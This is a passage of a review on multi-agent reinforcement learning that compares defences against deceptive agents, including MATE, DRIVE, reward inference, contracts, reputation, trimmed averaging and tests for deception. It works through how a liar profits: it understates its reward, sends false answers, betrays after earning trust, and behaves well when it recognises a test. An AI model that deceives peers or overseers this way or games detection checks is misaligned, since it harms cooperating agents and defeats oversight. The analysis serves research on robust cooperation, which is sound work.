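
An agent first checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected, given its reward and its estimate of what will follow. If so, it sends a token worth +x to each neighbour. Each neighbour then checks whether its own situation, with the token included, is at least as good as expected. It answers +x if it is and −x if it is not. The agent finally learns from

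its environment reward + the highest token it received + the lowest answer it received.

Because the formula uses the lowest answer, a satisfied majority cannot outvote one harmed neighbour. The formula also keeps the total reward between x below and 2x above the environment reward, which limits bribery. Phan and colleagues warn that much larger tokens could let one agent learn to "bribe" all the others.

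Phan and colleagues also seem to have seen a form of the abuse that Chelărescu described. In the two-player coin game, LIO groups earned about the same return as LOLA agents, but a smaller share of the coins they collected matched the collector's colour. Phan and colleagues infer that one LIO agent took most of the coins and rewarded the other for going elsewhere. MATE groups had the highest share of matching coins and the highest return.

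However, the check has to account for expected future rewards. A version of MATE that only compared the latest reward with the average reward up to that point ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

To test robustness, Phan and colleagues let one agent break the rules by taking no part in the exchange, never sending the opening token, or ignoring the answers to its own tokens. With four agents in the coin game, each violation reduced the group's return. The loss was greatest when the agent took no part, but even then the group did better than ordinary learners. With 12 agents in Harvest, none of the violations reduced the return. The coin results are group totals, so they do not show whether the rule-breaker benefited.

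None of these agents sent a false answer, which would be a more serious test. If an agent in Harvest picks an apple and sends its token to the neighbours it can see, a liar that wants the patch for itself can answer −1. That cancels the reward for the apple, whatever the other neighbours answer, because only the lowest answer counts. The liar can also answer +1 to agents that keep away, so if no other neighbour sends a lower answer, its answers make a difference of 2 points per step. That is far more than the 0.15 points needed to keep an agent in a corner in the earlier Harvest example, and the liar gives up none of its own reward, as it would with a zero-sum gift.

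MATE requires up to twice as many messages per step as one-way gifts. It may be possible to make it learn faster. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) let the token's value adapt during training and had agents penalise themselves for inequality. With four agents, this version learned faster than MATE. But its agents also tell each other whether their situation is improving, which gives a deceiver one more message to falsify.

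### DRIVE and the agent that understates its reward

DRIVE, the method of Altmann and colleagues, replaces the fixed token with a difference in rewards. An agent i whose situation is at least as good as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour j answers with

Δ = (j's average reward so far in this round of training) − (the reward i reported).

Agent i adds the lowest answer it receives to its own reward, and subtracts the lowest answer it gave to others.

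In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, answers −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with −3 − (−3) = 0. The exchange swaps their payoffs, so cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times. Agents trained with DRIVE or MATE cooperated most in the coin games and in a 12-player Harvest, where MATE agents cooperated slightly more than DRIVE agents. When the scale of the rewards changed during training, DRIVE's learning curve barely changed under three of the four schedules and dipped briefly under the fourth. Cooperation under MATE fell sharply in nearly every case, because its token stayed the same size when the rewards changed.

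All of this depends on truthful reports. The table shows what happens when the defector in the example understates its reward.

| Reported reward | Cooperator's answer | Defector learns from | Cooperator learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| −5 | +2 | +2 | −5 |

The defector gains one point for each point of understatement. At −5, it receives a bonus of 2 instead of a penalty of 3, and the bonus comes from its victim.

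Rejecting reports outside the game's range would rule out −5, but not every such bonus. If the agents have mostly cooperated, the partner's average is close to −1, so a single defection reported as −3 receives an answer of about +2.

However, the lie also weakens the partner's reason to cooperate. If the liar always defects and reports −5, the partner learns from a value of about −5 in the long run, whether it always cooperates or always defects. With a true report, it would learn from 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. The partner may therefore drift into defection, and only an experiment could show how long the liar would profit first.

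A defector can do better by telling the truth and ignoring the answer. Its partner keeps cooperating because its algorithm still learns from a value of 0 for cooperating, even though the partner's environment reward is −3 in every round. As with LIO, the compensation exists only in the value that the partner's algorithm learns from.

Altmann and colleagues discuss agents that stay silent, withhold answers or send false ones, and describe false answers as a weakness of the method. They did not run experiments with such agents or analyse what happens when an agent understates its reward. They do show that an agent that reports truthfully receives its penalty as long as one honest neighbour it has harmed answers. An agent that defects and never reports escapes the penalty, which they say is true of any scheme built on self-reported signals. They suggest random audits as one remedy.

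### Inferring rewards without asking

Agents can avoid false reports by not asking for reports and instead judging each other's rewards by their own. Mohamed and colleagues tested this approach in Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room in October 2026.

In Cleanup with five agents, those that saw each other's true rewards and valued the others' average gain harvested the most, about 1,530 apples per episode. But the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that inferred each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They also estimated what each agent was likely to earn later, since an agent that has just cleaned the river otherwise looks worse off than it is.

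In Harvest with seven agents, seeing each other's true rewards could do harm. Inequity-averse agents with this information almost stopped harvesting or fined each other so much that their average collective return was −1,935. Agents that inferred each other's rewards and valued the others' gains collected twice as much as ordinary PPO agents. Agents that had the same values but saw the true rewards collected even more, though nearly all the extra went to one agent.

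The method works less well when agents see less. With a view of 15 × 15 squares, the inequity-averse agents that had shared the work evenly in Cleanup earned nothing unless they had a memory. The more benevolent agents collected about 1,280 apples, while those given the true rewards collected about 1,900.

The defence adds little training time. For the first 20,000 steps (4% of training in Escape Room and 0.4% in the other two games), agents learned to estimate rewards but did not yet use the estimates. The computation required grows with the square of the number of agents, because each agent evaluates all the others.

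Mohamed and colleagues included no deceivers, and their agents received accurate records of what the others observed and did. Competing developers could falsify these records instead of the rewards if they had to supply them. Accurate inference also doesn't stop free-riding, because an agent that values others' gains may keep working for one that gives nothing back.

### Contracts and the right to refuse

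In Escape Room, an agent can cut its gifts to its partner once the partner has learned to pull the lever. A binding contract prevents this by fixing the amount in advance.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Christoffersen and colleagues' rule that a defector pays a cooperator 1.5 points makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. Defecting against a cooperator yields 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for defecting. But if the program that enforces the contract detects only a share q of defections, the expected payment is 1.5q. Defecting gains an agent 1 point before the payment, so q must be above two thirds to deter it. An agent that can hide its defections more than a third of the time can again profit from them.

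A contract's terms can also be one-sided. Without a contract, both agents defect and get 1 point each. One agent could propose mutual cooperation in return for 1.9 of the other's points. The other would still gain by accepting, because it would end up with 1.1 points, while the proposer would get 4.9. This deal would maximise the collective return without any lying. A vote on rules, as in the language-model fishery, gives the other agents more say in the terms.

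Christoffersen and colleagues' comparison of contracts with gifts in Harvest was about returns, not about how early the groups began to cooperate.

Agents without a contract can protect themselves by refusing gifts, but it is hard to decide which ones to refuse. If an agent in Escape Room refuses every gift that would lower its environment reward, it refuses the payment for pulling the lever, and the door stays shut. If it instead accepts any gift that raises its total reward, a large enough bribe will always work. To tell this payment from a bribe, the agent would have to know whether its owner would get any value from the gift.

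The closest thing to a test of refusal is Phan and colleagues' experiment with an agent that ignored the answers to its tokens. The group lost some of its return in the coin game and none in Harvest. But that agent was avoiding penalties, not protecting itself from bribes. Agents can also use refusal to manipulate others, as in *PIMbot*, where the manipulator gave rewards but ignored the ones it received.

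### Reputation and the choice of partners

Agents can also protect themselves by avoiding partners that have cheated before. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) studies how much agents need to know about each other for this to work. In each round, 30 agents each choose a partner and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent remembers only the last action it recorded for each of the others.

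When agents learned only from their own experience, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose to just over 40% when the chosen partner also learned from the match. When Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game, cooperation began to dominate around episode 12,500, and more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation from about episode 17,000. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but a second observer raised it above 90% again.

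Cooperation spread together with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last recorded action. Before tit-for-tat spread, agents that always cooperated were popular partners, but their good reputation could be dangerous because defectors learned to seek them out and a chosen agent could not refuse to play.

This experiment also gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off between speed and safety. Agents normally chose a random action 1% of the time. At 0.5%, cooperation began to grow only around episode 25,000. At 5%, the agents settled sooner, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More of them had learned to cooperate unconditionally, which made the population less able to resist defectors. A higher learning rate had a similar effect.

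Reputation gives agents little protection against a partner that behaves well until they trust it. In this game, when an agent defects after a long record of cooperation, only its victim and one observer, out of 29 other agents, learn that it defected. The rest still remember it as a cooperator. Because agents store only the last action, the defector can restore its reputation with those two by cooperating once with the victim and once in view of the observer.

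Even a perfect record of who has cheated would not always deter cheating. Suppose everyone avoids a known cheat, so it earns 1 point per round instead of 3. Cheating once gains an agent 1 point but loses it 2 points in every later round, so it is worthwhile only in the last round. If one round has stakes ten times as high, cheating in that round gains 10 points, which is worthwhile if fewer than five rounds remain after it. An agent that can return under a new name loses nothing by cheating in any round.

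Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe handling strangers by classifying each new partner from its past actions and responding with a policy suited to that type. Such a system will mistake a patient deceiver for a cooperator. They add that agents need to meet sufficiently varied behaviour during training, which would have to include patient deceivers.

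Leung and colleagues' observers always saw what really happened. The researchers suggest future work in which agents rely on recommendations from others, but a deceiver could then praise its accomplices or slander honest agents.

### Discarding extreme reports

When agents share beliefs, one deceiver can do a lot of damage by exaggerating. A simple defence is for each agent to discard a few of the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. If there are no more liars than reports discarded at each end, every remaining report falls within the range of the honest ones.

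The table below applies this rule to the earlier group of ten agents with equal influence, whose observations are right 80% of the time. Honest agents report evidence of 4 to 1, while liars reverse their evidence and exaggerate it to 199 to 1. The table shows how far the group's log-odds move towards the truth in an average round. A negative number means the group ends up believing the falsehood.

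| Liars | Plain average | Discard one at each end | Discard three at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.22 | 0.72 |

Discarding the three highest and three lowest reports prevents three liars from misleading the group, as they otherwise would have. In this example, it also makes honest groups learn faster. Wrong observations are in the minority, so discarding equal numbers from both ends removes a larger share of them than of the right ones.

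The rule slows learning much more when only a few agents know anything. Suppose that nine of the ten have uninformative observations and report even odds, while the tenth has the usual 80% accuracy. With a plain average, the group still learns at a rate of 0.08. If everyone discards the highest and lowest reports, the group learns nothing, because the informed agent's report is always one of the two. In the same way, the rule would discard an honest report from the only boat to find the last healthy fishing ground.

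The rule can tolerate only a minority of liars, because in a group of ten, each agent can discard at most four reports at each end and still have some left. If liars can tell different agents different things, the honest agents can be sure of reaching agreement only when fewer than a third of the group are liars. The rule also depends on the network. In a star, an outer agent has no other neighbour's report to compare with the hub's. In a ring, an agent has three reports, its own and its two neighbours', and keeps only one if it discards one at each end.

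A liar can also avoid standing out by reversing its evidence but claiming only 4 to 1, which makes it look like an honest agent with bad luck. It then cancels out at most one honest agent, so to stop the group from learning, liars would have to make up half of it.

### Testing agents for deception

Agents could instead look for deceivers by giving each other chances to cheat. Chelărescu objected that this means deliberately setting up temptations. Honest agents also fail such tests.

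If 10 of 1,000 agents are deceivers, a test that catches 90% of deceivers but also flags 5% of honest agents will flag 9 deceivers and about 50 honest agents. About 85% of the flagged agents are therefore innocent, and if the group excludes every flagged agent, it loses far more cooperators than deceivers. Repeating the test helps only if honest agents fail by chance, because an honest agent that has misunderstood the task will fail every time.

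Learning agents are especially likely to fail by chance because they explore. In Leung and colleagues' two-action game, an agent that acts at random 1% of the time picks the wrong action in 0.5% of decisions. Treating a single defection in 100 tests as proof would flag 39% of these honest agents, and 92% of those that act at random 5% of the time.

A more lenient test might flag an agent only after four defections in 100 encounters. It would flag 0.2% of honest agents at the lower exploration rate but 24% at the higher one. It would catch only about 2% of deceivers that cheat in 1% of encounters, and none that recognise a test and behave well during it. To make the tests more reliable, agents would have to explore less, which delayed cooperation by thousands of episodes in Leung and colleagues' experiment.

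### What the defences stop and what they cost

No experiment on these defences has measured both how soon agents cooperate and how well they withstand deliberate deception. Leung and colleagues come closest, but their defectors did not send false signals. The last column of the table therefore gives the nearest available evidence.

| Defence | Stops | Leaves open | Effect on speed or cooperation |
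|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Free-riding by agents that have it | Free-riding by agents without it; understated rewards | More cooperation in Cleanup, but most of the group must have it |
| Envy and fines | Overharvesting | Understated rewards | Large losses to fines |
| MATE | Bribes larger than a token | False answers | One rule-breaker lowered returns in the coin game, not in Harvest |
| DRIVE | Exploitation by agents that report truthfully and learn from the answers | Understated rewards; silence; ignored answers | Cooperation similar to MATE's; no test with liars |
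| Inferred rewards | False reports of reward | Falsified records; free-riding | About 12% fewer apples in Cleanup, shared evenly |
| Contracts | Payments that shrink or never arrive | Hidden breaches; one-sided terms | Higher returns than gifts with four or eight agents |
| Refusal | Unwanted incentives | Refusal of useful gifts; use by manipulators | Not measured directly |
| Choice of partners | Repeated cheating | Betrayal after a good record; false recommendations | Over 90% cooperation; under 80% when agents explored more to learn faster |
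| Discarding extreme reports | Exaggeration by a minority | Moderate lies; liars at hubs | By calculation, no loss if all are equally informed, total loss if only one is |
| Testing | Frequent cheating | Rare cheating; cheats that recognise tests | Not measured; less exploration would slow learning |
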